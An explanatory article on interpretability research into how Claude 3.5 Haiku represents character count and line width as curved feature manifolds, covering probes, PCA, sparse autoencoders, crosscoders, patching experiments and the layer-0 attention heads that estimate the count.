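# Curved feature manifolds for character count, position and line length in language models

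## The line-breaking task and the basic concepts

A feature manifold is a low-dimensional, usually curved set of points in a language model's internal activation space, along which the model encodes one continuous quantity, such as a length or a date. One case that researchers have worked out in detail is line breaking. Source code, chat logs, email archives, scanned articles and court rulings often have a fixed width, with a newline before any word that would cross the margin, so a model that learns to predict such text has to predict the newlines too. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how the company's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. Their findings are about that model and may not hold for the systems of 2026.

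The running example in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) is a short passage about engineers choosing a chemical element, with lines of at most 50 characters. In the archival edition, the last, unfinished line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word is almost certainly "aluminum". With the space before it and the full stop after it, that word needs ten characters, but the line has room for only eight, so the model must output a newline. A matching prompt gives the atomic number as 50. The next word is then "tin", which fits, so the model should output it on the same line.

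Getting this right requires four quantities. The *character count*, here 42, is the number of characters since the last newline, including those in the current token. The *line width*, here 50, is the maximum number of characters per line in this document. The *characters remaining*, here 8, is the difference between the two. The model has to compare this with the fourth quantity, the length of the next word, which it has not yet written.

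The prompt doesn't state the line width, so the model has to infer it from the existing lines. Each finished line shows that the width is at least that line's length but too small to also fit the next word. The two finished lines of the aluminum prompt have 49 and 47 characters, and together these bounds allow any width from 49 to 52. At 52, "aluminum." would just fit, so a newline is likely but not certain, and Haiku gave it a probability of 0.79. Gurnee and colleagues studied how the model makes approximate use of the preceding lines' lengths, but did not try to determine how well it exploits these bounds.

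### Tokens, the residual stream and attention

A language model receives text as a list of tokens, integers that each stand for a word, a piece of a word or a mark such as the newline. The integer for " called" does not encode the token's length of seven characters, and the input does not include the right-hand margin that a person can see. The model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and to break the line it must give the newline token the highest probability.

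For each token the model keeps a vector, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads and adds to. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) gives the standard update rule, here for the token at position $i$ and layer $\ell$:

$$x_i^{(\ell+1)} = x_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}_i^{(\ell)}$$

The MLP is a small feed-forward network that works on each token separately, while attention brings in information from other tokens. Since layers only add to the vector, a much later layer can still read an estimate of the count that an early layer wrote at "called". Different subspaces of the vector (sets of directions within it) can hold different kinds of information, so the vector can hold the count along with information about chemistry and grammar.

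An *attention head* moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. It turns the current token's vector into a query and each available token's vector into a key, and scores every pair by an inner product. A softmax then exponentiates the scores and rescales them into positive weights that sum to one, so that a key with a clearly higher score takes most of the weight. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, and leaving aside a normalisation step, the weights and the head's output are

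$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{out}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV},$$

where $d_h$ is the dimension of the head's queries and keys. The matrix $W_{QK}$ is the *QK circuit*, which decides which tokens the head attends to. The matrix $W_{OV}$ is the *OV circuit*, which decides what the head copies from them into the residual stream. Line-breaking needs such a transfer. In Haiku the count of 42 sits at "called", the line width sits at the newline tokens further back, and only attention can bring the two together.

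### Reading and altering activations

A *probe* is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a quantity from activations. In the example, a good probe would take the residual stream at "called" and return 42 or a number close to it. Ferrando and colleagues point out that an accurate probe establishes a correlation between activations and labels but gives no evidence that the model uses the information. The probe may also have learned the task on its own, so some researchers train a second probe on randomised data for comparison.

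*Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds perpendicular directions in a cloud of points, ordered by how much the points vary along them. Averaging the residual stream over all tokens with a character count of 1, then over all those with a count of 2, and so on to 150, gives 150 points in a high-dimensional space. PCA shows how few directions account for nearly all the variation between these points. It can also be used to plot them in two or three dimensions, though a plot of the first three components leaves out any variation along the others.

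To find out whether the model uses what a probe can read, researchers have to interfere. *Ablation* removes part of an activation, for instance by setting its components in some subspace to zero. If the model then gets newlines wrong and other tokens mostly right, the subspace mattered for breaking lines. *Patching* replaces part of an activation with a value from another input. For the aluminum prompt, Gurnee and colleagues changed an activation $a$ to

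$$a_{\text{patched}} = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c,$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average activation over all tokens with a character count of $c$. With a small $c$, a model that relies on this part of the activation should behave as if the line had plenty of room, and write "aluminum" where it had written a newline. Both methods have known weaknesses. Zeroing can push the network into states that no real text produces, and Ferrando and colleagues also describe cases in which later components compensate for the damage, so that a part looks less important than it is.

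### Dictionary features and the single-direction assumption

Probes can only find features that researchers have thought to look for. Dictionary learning instead searches the activations for recurring components without specifying them in advance. Individual neurons don't reveal these components well, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular.

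A *sparse autoencoder* tries to undo the mixing. It is a separate small network with two halves. The encoder turns an activation $z$ with $d$ components into a longer list $h(z)$ of $m$ feature activations, and the decoder rebuilds $z$ from that list:

$$h(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((z - b_{\text{dec}})W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat z = h(z)\,W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the $b$ terms are constant offsets. Training minimises

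$$\mathcal L = \lVert z - \hat z\rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert h(z)\rVert_1 .$$

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the feature activations and so pushes most of them to zero on any given token; $\alpha$ sets its strength. After training, each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction in activation space, and that direction together with the encoder's rule for when it is active is a *dictionary feature*. A feature behaves much like a probe but comes without a label, so a researcher has to work out afterwards, from the texts on which it is active, whether it stands for chemistry or for being 40 characters into a line. The reconstruction is also never exact. Ferrando and colleagues cite a study in which autoencoders missed 1 to 15 percent of the variance.

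Haiku's features come from a variant, the *crosscoder*, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. A feature that stays in the residual stream for ten layers would turn up ten times in ten separate autoencoders. A crosscoder gives it one activation $f_i$ and a separate decoder direction $W^{l}_{\text{dec},i}$ for each layer $l$, and trains on all the layers at once:

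$$\mathcal L = \sum_l \lVert a^l - \hat a^l\rVert^2 + \sum_l \sum_i f_i\,\lVert W^{l}_{\text{dec},i}\rVert$$

Here $a^l$ is the activation at layer $l$ and $\hat a^l$ is its reconstruction. Gurnee and colleagues used a "weakly causal" crosscoder with ten million features, in which each feature reads from a single layer and helps reconstruct that layer and all later ones. This gives a much simpler picture of how features depend on each other, but Lindsey and colleagues warn that the causal relationships found with a crosscoder probably differ from those in the underlying model.

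All of this builds on the *linear representation hypothesis*, an idea about how networks store concepts. In the classic example, subtracting the word vector for "Spain" from the one for "Madrid" and adding the one for "France" gives a vector close to "Paris", as if one direction represented being a capital. Stated carefully, the hypothesis says that features occupy linear *subspaces*, which may have several dimensions. Many researchers work with a narrower version, in which a concept is a single direction and the distance along it gives the concept's strength. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) treats the narrower version as something sparse autoencoders have demonstrated. But an autoencoder assigns one direction to each feature by construction, so its output is weak evidence that the model itself represents each concept this way.

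A single direction seems a natural way to represent a concept like positive sentiment, but the right representation for a character count is less obvious. A model could use one direction, with 42 twice as far out as 21, or 150 perpendicular directions, one for each possible value. Gurnee and colleagues argue that one dimension is too few and 150 are more than necessary.

### Feature manifolds

Gurnee and colleagues propose that models represent quantities like this along a curve instead. On a mountain road, one number, the distance from the bottom, fixes where a car is, but the road winds through three dimensions. The *intrinsic dimension* of a manifold is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. The *embedding dimension* (Gurnee and colleagues write "extrinsic") is the number of dimensions of the flat space that contains it. The road has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and an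 embedding dimension of 3. For a count with $N$ possible values, they expect an intrinsic dimension of 1 and an embedding dimension $d$ with $1 < d \ll N$. Haiku's representation of the character count follows a twisting curve in about six dimensions.

When a model represents a value with a single direction, the value is the activation's length along that direction. On a curved manifold, the value depends instead on where along the curve the activation points, so the vector's length can represent something else, such as how confident the estimate is. In both cases, layers add vectors to the residual stream and attention heads take inner products. Dictionary features are still useful for describing a manifold, because several of them can each cover a stretch of the same curve.

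Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work on multidimensional features, such as those for the months of the year, and credit Alexander Modell and colleagues with a more formal account of feature manifolds. Their own contribution was to follow such curves through a whole computation.

### The test texts and the first map of the computation

This required text in which every quantity has a known value at every token. The researchers took a varied corpus of prose, removed all newlines, and broke each line at the last word boundary within $k$ characters, using 28 widths ($k = 15, 20, \ldots, 150$). At $k = 40$, the first line of the Gettysburg Address ends in "our" and has 34 characters, because adding "fathers" would bring it to 42. The second line has exactly 40. This setting is cleaner than much real text, where the width can change partway through a document. The study did not examine how Haiku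 handles such changes.

On 200 passages of the clean version, with line widths from 20 to 140 characters, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability by the third line. Even with a perfect count, it would still make some errors because it can guess the next word wrong. Small models can also learn this task. Gurnee and colleagues cite work by Eric Michaud and others, who sorted the abilities of a 70-million-parameter model into clusters and found newline prediction in fixed-width text among the top 400.

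An *attribution graph* gave the first view of the mechanism. Its nodes are the dictionary features active on one prompt, and its edges show how strongly one feature excites or inhibits another. On the aluminum prompt, two position features were active at "called", one responding to character counts of roughly 35 to 55 and the other to 45 to 65. Together with features for the width of the previous line, they activated features for closeness to the line's limit. A separate path led to a feature that promotes the word "aluminum". Both paths led to a late feature that is active when the next word would overrun the line. This feature was the most influential in the graph, and it made a newline more likely and "aluminum" less likely.

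Gurnee and colleagues had first tried to work out the mechanism without the graph, by probing and patching alone, partly to test whether dictionary features were worth having. They report that this went badly. They did not know to separate line width from character count, they did not expect the width to be present only at newline tokens, and some of their probes targeted blends of quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. The features also took work to interpret, since dozens of them looked vaguely related to newlines and their roles became clear only on the rewrapped texts. This evidence is one team's recollection rather than a controlled comparison, and the team builds dictionary methods. One mistake they list concerns the shape of the representation. Their first probes were one-dimensional linear regressions, which assume that the count lies along a single line.

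## How the character count is represented

A one-dimensional regression predicts the character count very accurately from Haiku's residual stream after layer 1. Gurnee and colleagues fitted one with an $R^2$ of 0.985, which means it accounted for 98.5% of the variation in the count. For counts spread evenly between 1 and 150, the typical error would be about 5 characters.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that a linear probe's high score on the character count does not show that the model stores the count as a distance along a straight line. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, treats a high probe score as a sign that a language model encodes spatial information linearly.

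### Why a linear probe also succeeds on a curve

A linear probe picks one direction $w$ in activation space and reads the count as $w^{\mathsf T}x + b$. For this to work, the activations have to rise steadily with the count along that one direction. What they do in every other direction makes no difference. A helix is a simple example:

$$\gamma(c) = (r\cos\omega c,\; r\sin\omega c,\; hc)$$

As the count $c$ grows, the first two coordinates go round a circle of radius $r$, and the third rises by $h$ per character. A probe that divides the third coordinate by $h$ recovers the count exactly, so its $R^2$ is 1 even though it doesn't detect the curve. If the circle is wide compared with the third coordinate's total rise, most of the variation between points is in the two coordinates that the probe ignores.

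Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, showed that this test is easy to pass. They drew random points from a square, put each point's two coordinates through 256 random cosine functions and fed the results into a small neural network. Even when the network was untrained, a linear probe on its output recovered the two coordinates almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide. They then did the reverse regression, predicting the network's output from the coordinates. For a network of width 1,024 trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the reverse $R^2$ was 0.99, so the output was close to a flat copy of the square. For the untrained network it was only about 0.2, because the points lay on a surface that bent in directions the probe did not use.

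These experiments covered a simulation and vision models, not language models, and the reverse test needs some care when applied to a residual stream. The vector at "called" also holds information about chemistry and grammar, so the count would predict only a small part of the vector whatever the shape of the code. Averaging over many tokens with the same count removes most of this unrelated content. If the averages for different counts lay on a straight line, one principal component would account for all the variation between them. In Haiku, it takes six components to account for 95 percent of the variation. The model may still encode the count faithfully, because, as Kutluozen and colleagues point out, a quantity encoded faithfully along a curve also gets a low reverse score.

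A formula from Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, makes the relation between curves and probes more precise. A curve that represents a value $z$ in $d$ dimensions has the form

$$\phi(z) = u_1 f_1(z) + \dots + u_d f_d(z),$$

where each $u_k$ is a direction in activation space and each $f_k$ is a function of $z$ that a linear probe can read. An ordinary regression only checks whether some weighted sum of these functions gives $z$ itself. Modell's method searches for the functions as well as the directions. He applied it to Llama 2-7b, an open-weight language model, using the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books. Earlier work had already shown that a linear probe can read the year. Modell found that linear probes can also read several other functions of the year, some of them more precisely than the year itself, and that they can roughly separate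 each decade from the rest. On a straight line, a single linear threshold can't pick out the 1980s, because it can only cut the line in two.

The regression direction in Haiku is real, and any later layer could read it. But its $R^2$ doesn't show how the activations vary with the count in other directions, or which directions the later layers use.

### Four ways to read the count

Gurnee and colleagues describe the representation as a set of features, as a subspace, as a curve and as a set of probes. Each description has its own procedure for computing a count from an activation $x$.

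The researchers started by looking for the relevant features among ten million. They averaged each feature's activation over all tokens with the same count. Plotted against the count, these averages form the feature's *tuning curve*. Ten features in layers 1 and 2 had smooth tuning curves that varied strongly with the count. Each responds to a limited range of counts, and for most counts, two of them are active. In terms of features, the model's estimate is the list of ten activations, $f_1(x), \dots, f_{10}(x)$. At "called", for instance, two features are active, and a strong response from the one for lower counts with a weak response from the one for higher counts would point to a count in the low forties. Features are most useful for getting oriented, because a researcher can see in the attribution graph where the count is present and which later features depend on it.

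The subspace comes from the averages $\mu_c$, one for each count from 1 to 150, which Gurnee and colleagues took after layer 2. PCA on these 150 vectors gave the six components that capture 95 percent of the variance. With these six directions as the columns of a matrix $U$, the projection of an activation is

$$\pi(x) = U^{\mathsf T} x,$$

a list of six numbers. The subspace alone doesn't turn these into a count, but it does give a measure of similarity, since two tokens have similar counts if their projections are close together. It is the most convenient view for causal experiments, because a researcher can delete or overwrite six coordinates and leave everything else in the residual stream alone.

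Inside the subspace, the means for successive counts form a curve, and with the curve one can assign a number to an activation. The estimate is the point on the curve closest to the projection:

$$\hat c(x) = \arg\min_c \,\lVert \pi(x) - \pi(\mu_c)\rVert$$

The length of $\pi(x)$ indicates how confident the estimate is. This view helps explain how attention heads produce and compare counts, because a head's effect on all 150 values becomes a single movement of the curve. Rebuilding the activations from the ten features alone and averaging the results for each count gave nearly the same curve, with slight kinks.

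For the last view, the researchers trained 150 logistic probes together, one for each count. Stacking their weight vectors as the rows of a matrix $P$ gives

$$p(c \mid x) = \operatorname{softmax}(Px)_c .$$

The probes return a probability for every possible count instead of a single best guess. After layer 1, their root mean squared error was 5 characters. The probes' weight vectors are in the same space as the activations, so a researcher can multiply them by an attention head's QK or OV matrix to see from the weights how the head treats each count.

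Neither the regression nor the accuracy of these probes shows what shape the representation has. Even if all the activations lay on a straight line, 150 linear score functions with different slopes and offsets could each be the highest over its own stretch of the line. But then one direction would be enough for all the weight vectors, and in Haiku their first six principal components account for only 82 percent of their variance. This is lower than the 95 percent for the mean activations, but the difference is not very surprising, because the two figures come from different layers and a probe's weights depend on how noisy each direction is as well as on where the means lie.

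*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar family of probes for the mean of a normal distribution, with values from 300 to 700 in steps of 50. Each probe worked well only near its own value, and its performance fell with distance along the curve. Interpolating between the probes for 300 and 400 approximated the probe for 350 without retraining. These results are what one would expect from a continuous curve approximated by flat pieces. If the model had used an unrelated code for each value, the interpolation should have failed.

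The four views of Haiku's count agree well, but they aren't fully independent evidence. The subspace and the curve come from the same 150 averages, and the probes were trained on the same labels. The crosscoder is the most independent of the four because it learned its features without labels, though the researchers chose the ten features by how they varied with the count.

### The shape of the curve

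Along the first three principal components, the mean activations look like a helix. Along components 4 to 6, they form a more complicated twist. Both are partial views of the same curve, projected onto different components.

The curve separates low counts better than high ones. Features for higher counts respond to wider ranges, and the response curves of the logistic probes widen in the same way. Gurnee and colleagues call this dilation and compare it to number perception in people and animals, which also becomes less precise as numbers get larger. The probes' error of 5 characters is an overall figure, and the error is probably smaller near the start of a line and larger towards the end of a long line.

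The representation of the character count gets sharper after layer 1, where its error is 5 characters. An error of that size seems too large for a case like the aluminum prompt, in which the word is only two characters too long. When the researchers compared probes trained after layers 0, 1, 2 and 3, the similarity between a given count and its neighbours fell off more steeply with each layer. As the counts get further apart, the similarity drops below zero and then rises again. This pattern, known as ringing, arises when many distinguishable points have to fit into a few dimensions.

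### What the averages hide

The 95 percent figure and the helix both describe means, and the mean for a count of 42 may not resemble any token with that count. Bassi and Tomar (2026) raise this problem for their own work in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*. The curve of means would look the same even if the tokens averaged into one mean were widely scattered or fell into several clusters.

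Their data also show that one outlier can produce a high variance figure without any fine-grained ordering. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model, they averaged activations by how deeply a token was nested in brackets, and one component explained over 90 percent of the variance between the means at middle and late layers. Yet at layer 8 the means for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical in direction, and only depth 0 stood apart. Haiku's means do follow one another in order along the curve, but this has to be checked separately from the percentage.

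The regression and logistic probes both make their predictions on single tokens, so an error of about 5 characters means that individual activations carry a usable estimate of the character count. The activations could still be spread out in directions that don't affect the estimate.

Averaging may also make the curve look smoother than it is. The mean of several points scattered along a bend lies on the inside of the bend. Suppose that the estimates at individual tokens scatter around the true count with a standard deviation $\sigma$, following a normal distribution, and that one coordinate of the curve oscillates with a period of $T$ characters. Averaging then multiplies the size of the oscillation by

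$$e^{-\frac12 (2\pi\sigma/T)^2}.$$

With $\sigma = 5$, an oscillation with a period of 150 characters loses about 2 percent of its amplitude, while one with a period of 30 characters loses about 42 percent. If the scatter is similar to the probes' error, single activations could follow a curve with more fine structure, and perhaps more dimensions, than the means do.

The character count is also correlated with other properties of the text. A count of 10 occurs in every document, but a count of 145 occurs only in documents with very wide lines. Since Gurnee and colleagues pooled all 28 line widths, their means for high counts come from a different mix of documents than their means for low counts. They also found three features that respond to counts of about 20 to 45 but depend on the width in different ways. One is active at all widths, another is more active in documents with long lines,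 and the third is more active near the end of the line. So two tokens with the same count don't always have the same representation, and a single pooled curve doesn't show the difference. The mixture of widths is unlikely to cause the curvature, though, because T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped every text at 150 characters and still found curved paths in several open-weight models.

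The number of tokens in the line is harder to separate from the character count. A token averages about 4.5 characters, so a token with a character count of 42 is usually the ninth or tenth in its line. The mean for 42 therefore also includes any representation of the token count, and the means alone can't show which of the two the model is tracking.

### Removing and replacing the count

To test whether Haiku uses the subspace, Gurnee and colleagues first removed it. At a single early layer they took the top $k$ principal components of the 150 means, as columns of a matrix $U_k$, and set the activation's components along them to zero:

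$$x' = x - U_k U_k^{\mathsf T} x$$

They then measured the model's loss, which is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. As a control, they removed a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. Removing the count subspace had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a newline. Elsewhere the model predicted the text about as well as before.

The random control is weak because in a space of, say, 3,000 dimensions, six random directions contain on average only 0.2 percent of a vector's squared length, so removing them hardly changes anything. The comparison between newlines and other tokens is more informative, because the researchers removed the same directions in both cases. If the damage had come simply from removing an important part of the activation, the other predictions should have suffered too.

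An experiment like this can't show that the subspace is reserved for the character count. In superposition, other features may share the same directions, and zeroing the directions removes those features too. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it matters less here because the count subspace is used at almost every token, which leaves less room for sharing. They also measured the model's own predictions, whereas Bassi and Tomar replaced the top three directions in their models and measured how much worse a probe then did. Bassi and Tomar note that their result shows that information is concentrated in those directions, but not that the model's behaviour depends on them.

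The replacement experiment is more specific, since it predicts what the model should do for each substituted count. Gurnee and colleagues patched the end of the aluminum prompt, as described earlier, by adding the difference $\mu_c - \mu_{42}$ to the activation $a$. They did this once with the whole difference and once with only the part inside the six-dimensional subspace:

$$a_{6} = a + UU^{\mathsf T}(\mu_c - \mu_{42})$$

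They made the change at three adjacent early layers and at the last two tokens, "also" and "called", because the attribution graph had position features on both tokens. To keep the two consistent, they gave "also" a count six lower than "called". (" called" has seven characters with its space, but a difference of one is small compared with the probes' error.) Since "aluminum." needs ten characters and the line width is 50, a model with a perfect count should stop breaking the line once $c$ is 40 or less. The six-dimensional version was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line.

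How much weight this result deserves depends partly on how the researchers chose the subspace. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, studied patches that change a model's output more than replacing the entire activation does. Let $z$ be the log odds of one answer over another, here of a newline over "aluminum", let $g$ be its gradient with respect to the activation, and let $\delta$ be the full change to the activation. For small changes,

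$$\Delta z \approx g^{\mathsf T}\delta = g^{\mathsf T}UU^{\mathsf T}\delta + g^{\mathsf T}(I - UU^{\mathsf T})\delta .$$

The effects of the two perpendicular parts add up approximately to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole if the other pushes the output in the opposite direction, and a method that searches for the largest effect will tend to select such parts. In one example, a learned direction shifted a small model's judgement of a film review three times as far as replacing the whole state did. PCA does not have this tendency because it chooses directions from the activations without using the output. Gurnee and colleagues can also compare the effect of the six-dimensional patch with that of the full difference of means, although the additive approximation may not hold for a shift as large as the one from 42 to 10.

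*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes another way patching a subspace can mislead. Suppose one direction varies with the quantity of interest but has no effect on the output, while a second direction would affect the output but never varies in practice. A patch along the diagonal between them picks up a difference in the first and writes part of it into the second, which changes the output through a route the model doesn't normally use. PCA on the means offers some protection against this. A direction along which all 150 means agree is perpendicular to every principal component, so patching those components can't change the activation along it.

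The replacement test is limited because it used a single prompt and because the means also reflect everything correlated with the character count, including the number of tokens in the line. Modell found similar evidence for release years. He took vectors that trace the curve for release years and added them to the activations of Llama 2-7b, which influenced the year the model gave when completing prompts about well-known songs, films and books.

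Neither experiment on Haiku shows whether the model uses the curve or only a single linear direction. Ablation removes the whole subspace, including any steadily rising direction within it. Replacement moves the activation along the curve, which also changes its position along the direction found by the linear regression. A model that used only that direction could therefore have produced the same results in both experiments. Distinguishing the two possibilities would require shifting the activation along the regression direction alone, then along the remaining directions alone, and comparing the effects on newlines. The published comparison is instead between the six-dimensional patch and the full one. The evidence that Haiku uses the curvature comes from the attention heads that compare the count with the line width.

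## How attention heads build the count from token lengths

Haiku has to compute the character count and the line width before it can compare them. It first looks up each token's number in a large table to get a vector called the token's *embedding*. When layer 0 begins, the residual stream contains only this embedding, so the first attention heads have to get each token's length from it.

### Token lengths in the embeddings

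Gurnee and colleagues averaged the token embeddings for each token length from 1 to 14 characters and ran PCA on the averages. The first three components account for 70 percent of the variance. The averages lie roughly on a circle in the plane of the first two components and oscillate along the third. A linear map can divide the circle into an arc of short tokens and an arc of long ones, which is roughly the distinction the counting heads use, but it can't straighten the circle.

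Gurnee and colleagues also found dictionary features at layer 0 for short, medium and long words. These features overlap, so a token can activate two of them. Some common tokens activate none, and the researchers suspect that each such token's own feature has partly absorbed the length information.

The averages probably don't isolate length completely. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) notes that short words tend to be frequent function words, such as "of" and "the", while long words are more often rare content words. Some of the distance between the two-character and ten-character averages may therefore come from frequency or meaning. The type of probe also matters when comparing Haiku with other models. *Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models on Surface Information of Tokens* (2024) tries to recover token lengths from the embeddings of BERT, T5 and LLaMA2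 with a small neural network. Such a network can detect nonlinear patterns, but the OV circuit of an attention head applies only a linear map, so the head might not be able to extract a length that the network can.

### A counter with one head

As a toy model, Gurnee and colleagues describe how a single head could count characters. By default the head puts all its attention on the last newline, which serves as an *attention sink*. Each token after the newline takes a fixed share $\alpha$ of the attention, so after $j$ tokens the newline has $1-\alpha j$ left. The OV circuit turns the newline into a zero vector and a token of $\ell$ characters into $\ell v$, where $v$ is a fixed direction. For a line with tokens of lengths $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_j$ and a character count of $c$, the output is

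$$(1-\alpha j)\cdot 0 + \sum_{t=1}^{j} \alpha\,\ell_t\, v = \alpha\, c\, v .$$

This is an exact count, stored as a distance along one direction. With $\alpha = 1/40$, a count of 42 gives $1.05\,v$ and a count of 84 gives $2.1\,v$. The construction works only for lines of up to $1/\alpha$ tokens, because at that length the attention on the newline has fallen to zero.

A softmax makes the fixed shares hard to achieve. Suppose the head ignores everything before the newline, and the newline's score exceeds that of each later token by a constant amount. The newline's weight is then $K/(K+j)$ for some constant $K$, and each later token gets $1/(K+j)$. The output is $c\,v/(K+j)$. Since a token averages about 4.5 characters, $c$ is about $4.5j$, and the output levels off towards $4.5\,v$ as the line gets longer. Such a head could tell 10 characters from 20 much more easily than 110 from 120. To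 keep the shares fixed, the newline's score would have to fall at a specific rate as the line grows.

### What the layer-0 heads do

The counting heads in Haiku use the newline as an attention sink, but each head moves its attention away from the newline at a different point in the line. Gurnee and colleagues left the MLPs out when tracing these heads because the outputs of attention heads affect the count representation four times as much. They focused on the first two layers because probes can already decode the count reasonably well after layer 0.

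Two numbers, $s_h$ and $r_h$, describe the attention pattern of a layer-0 head $h$. For the first $s_h$ tokens after a newline, the head attends only to the newline. It then starts to spread its attention over the recent tokens, up to $r_h$ of them, and the weight on the newline falls to zero. That weight therefore roughly measures how many tokens the line has so far.

To find out what a head writes, the researchers multiplied three sets of weights. Let $e_t$ be the average embedding of tokens with $t$ characters and $p_c$ the weight vector of the probe for a character count of $c$, both as row vectors. The product

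$$e_t\, W_{OV}^{h}\, p_c^{\mathsf T}$$

gives the amount by which attending to a token of length $t$ raises or lowers the evidence for a count of $c$. The researchers computed the same product for the newline's embedding. In later layers the input to a head is a mixture of many things, but in layer 0 it is just the embeddings, apart from a normalisation step, so these products describe the head fairly directly.

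The heads' outputs follow a rule of thumb that estimates the character count from the number of tokens and the median token length $\mu$, about 4 characters. When a head attends to the newline, it promotes counts around $s_h\,\mu$. When it doesn't attend to the newline at all, the line must have at least $s_h + r_h$ tokens, and the head promotes counts around $(s_h + r_h)\,\mu$. It then raises this estimate if the tokens it attends to are longer than about 4 characters and lowers it if they are shorter. Most of these heads also attend more to longer tokens, so the QK circuit also accounts for length to some extent.

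On this account, the model starts from the number of tokens and then adjusts for their lengths. Where the adjustment is incomplete, the average activations for each character count should still partly reflect the token count.

### One head on an invented line

Gurnee and colleagues describe one head, L0H1 (head 1 of layer 0), in more detail. It attends to the newline for about the first four tokens, counting the newline, and then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens. While it attends to the newline, it promotes counts from 5 to 20 and suppresses counts from 30 to 80. This makes sense because the line has at most three tokens at that point, and three tokens usually total about 15 characters and rarely more than 30.

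Once L0H1 stops attending to the newline, it defaults to a count of 40, or about eight tokens of about five characters each, including spaces. If the tokens it attends to have fewer than 4 characters, it promotes counts from 10 to 35 and suppresses those above 40. If they have 5 or more, it does the opposite. When it splits its attention between the newline and other tokens, its output is a weighted mixture of its outputs for each.

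This example uses invented numbers. Take the line "The old harbour master kept a small brass lamp in the window", and assume that each word is one token together with the space before it. The head's estimate is 16 when all its attention is on the newline. When none is, the estimate is eight times the average length of the last five tokens, or of all the tokens so far if there are fewer, which gives 40 if they average five characters. The newline has all the attention through the third word, and its share then falls by 0.2 with each word, reaching zero at the eighth. While attention is split, the estimate is an average of the two values, weighted by the newline's share and the remainder.

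| Word | Position in line | True count | Attention on newline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| old | 2 | 7 | 1.0 | 16 |
| master | 4 | 22 | 0.8 | 22 |
| a | 6 | 29 | 0.4 | 31 |
| brass | 8 | 41 | 0 | 42 |
| window | 12 | 60 | 0 | 40 |

At "a", for example, the last five tokens have 4, 8, 7, 5 and 2 characters, an average of 5.2. Eight times this is 41.6, and the weighted average is $0.4 \times 16 + 0.6 \times 41.6 \approx 31$.

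The correction matters more when the words are unusual in length. After "It is up to me if we go", the line also has eight tokens, but only 23 characters. The last five tokens have three characters each, so the estimate is 24. A head that only counted tokens would estimate 40.

At "window", the estimate is 20 characters too low. The head no longer attends to the newline, only to the last five tokens, so it can't distinguish a line of eight words from a line of twelve. The low estimates at the start are inaccurate for a similar reason, since the head's attention is the same for the first three words. The estimates also simplify what the head does. L0H1 writes a vector that raises the evidence for a range of counts and lowers it for others, and an equal mixture of the vectors for 16 and 40 may not represent 28.

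### Why it takes several heads

Other layer-0 heads shift their attention away from the newline earlier or later than L0H1, so together they cover more of the line. Gurnee and colleagues identify five important ones, including one that attends to the previous token. When they projected each head's average output onto the first three principal components of the count probes, it lay almost on a straight line, while the sum of the outputs formed a curve.

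The straight lines follow from how attention works. Leaving out the length correction, a head writes a mixture of two vectors, $a_h$ when it attends to the newline and $b_h$ when it attends to average tokens. If $w_h$ is its attention on the newline, its output is

$$w_h a_h + (1-w_h)\, b_h = b_h + w_h\,(a_h - b_h).$$

As the line grows, $w_h$ falls from 1 to 0 and the output moves along the straight segment from $a_h$ to $b_h$. The circle of token lengths in the embeddings has little effect on this path, because the head averages over several tokens of different lengths, and the result is usually close to that of an average token.

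With a second head, the path traced by the summed output can turn a corner. Suppose the first head moves its attention away from the newline between the fourth and eighth tokens, and the second does so between the ninth and sixteenth. The sum of their outputs moves first along $b_1 - a_1$ and then along $b_2 - a_2$. If these directions are perpendicular, the path is L-shaped, and if the two transitions overlap, the corner is rounded. The segments from five heads can span at most five dimensions, although the length corrections can add more.

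Gurnee and colleagues conclude that several heads have to cooperate to produce the curve. This holds for attention's contribution, since each head's output is a weighted sum of inputs that have little curvature. But an MLP could bend a straight line on its own. Attention has four times as much influence as the MLPs, which is a good reason to start with the heads, but the account doesn't explain the MLPs' smaller contribution.

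The heads in layer 1 have better inputs than those in layer 0, because every token's residual stream now contains a first estimate of the character count. They use this estimate and, like the layer-0 heads, adjust for token length. Multiplying the layer-0 count probes through the OV circuit of a layer-1 head shows how the head turns an earlier estimate into evidence for a new one. Since these inputs already lie along a curve, a single layer-1 head's output can also be curved, and the sum over heads is a more complicated curve than the one after layer 0.

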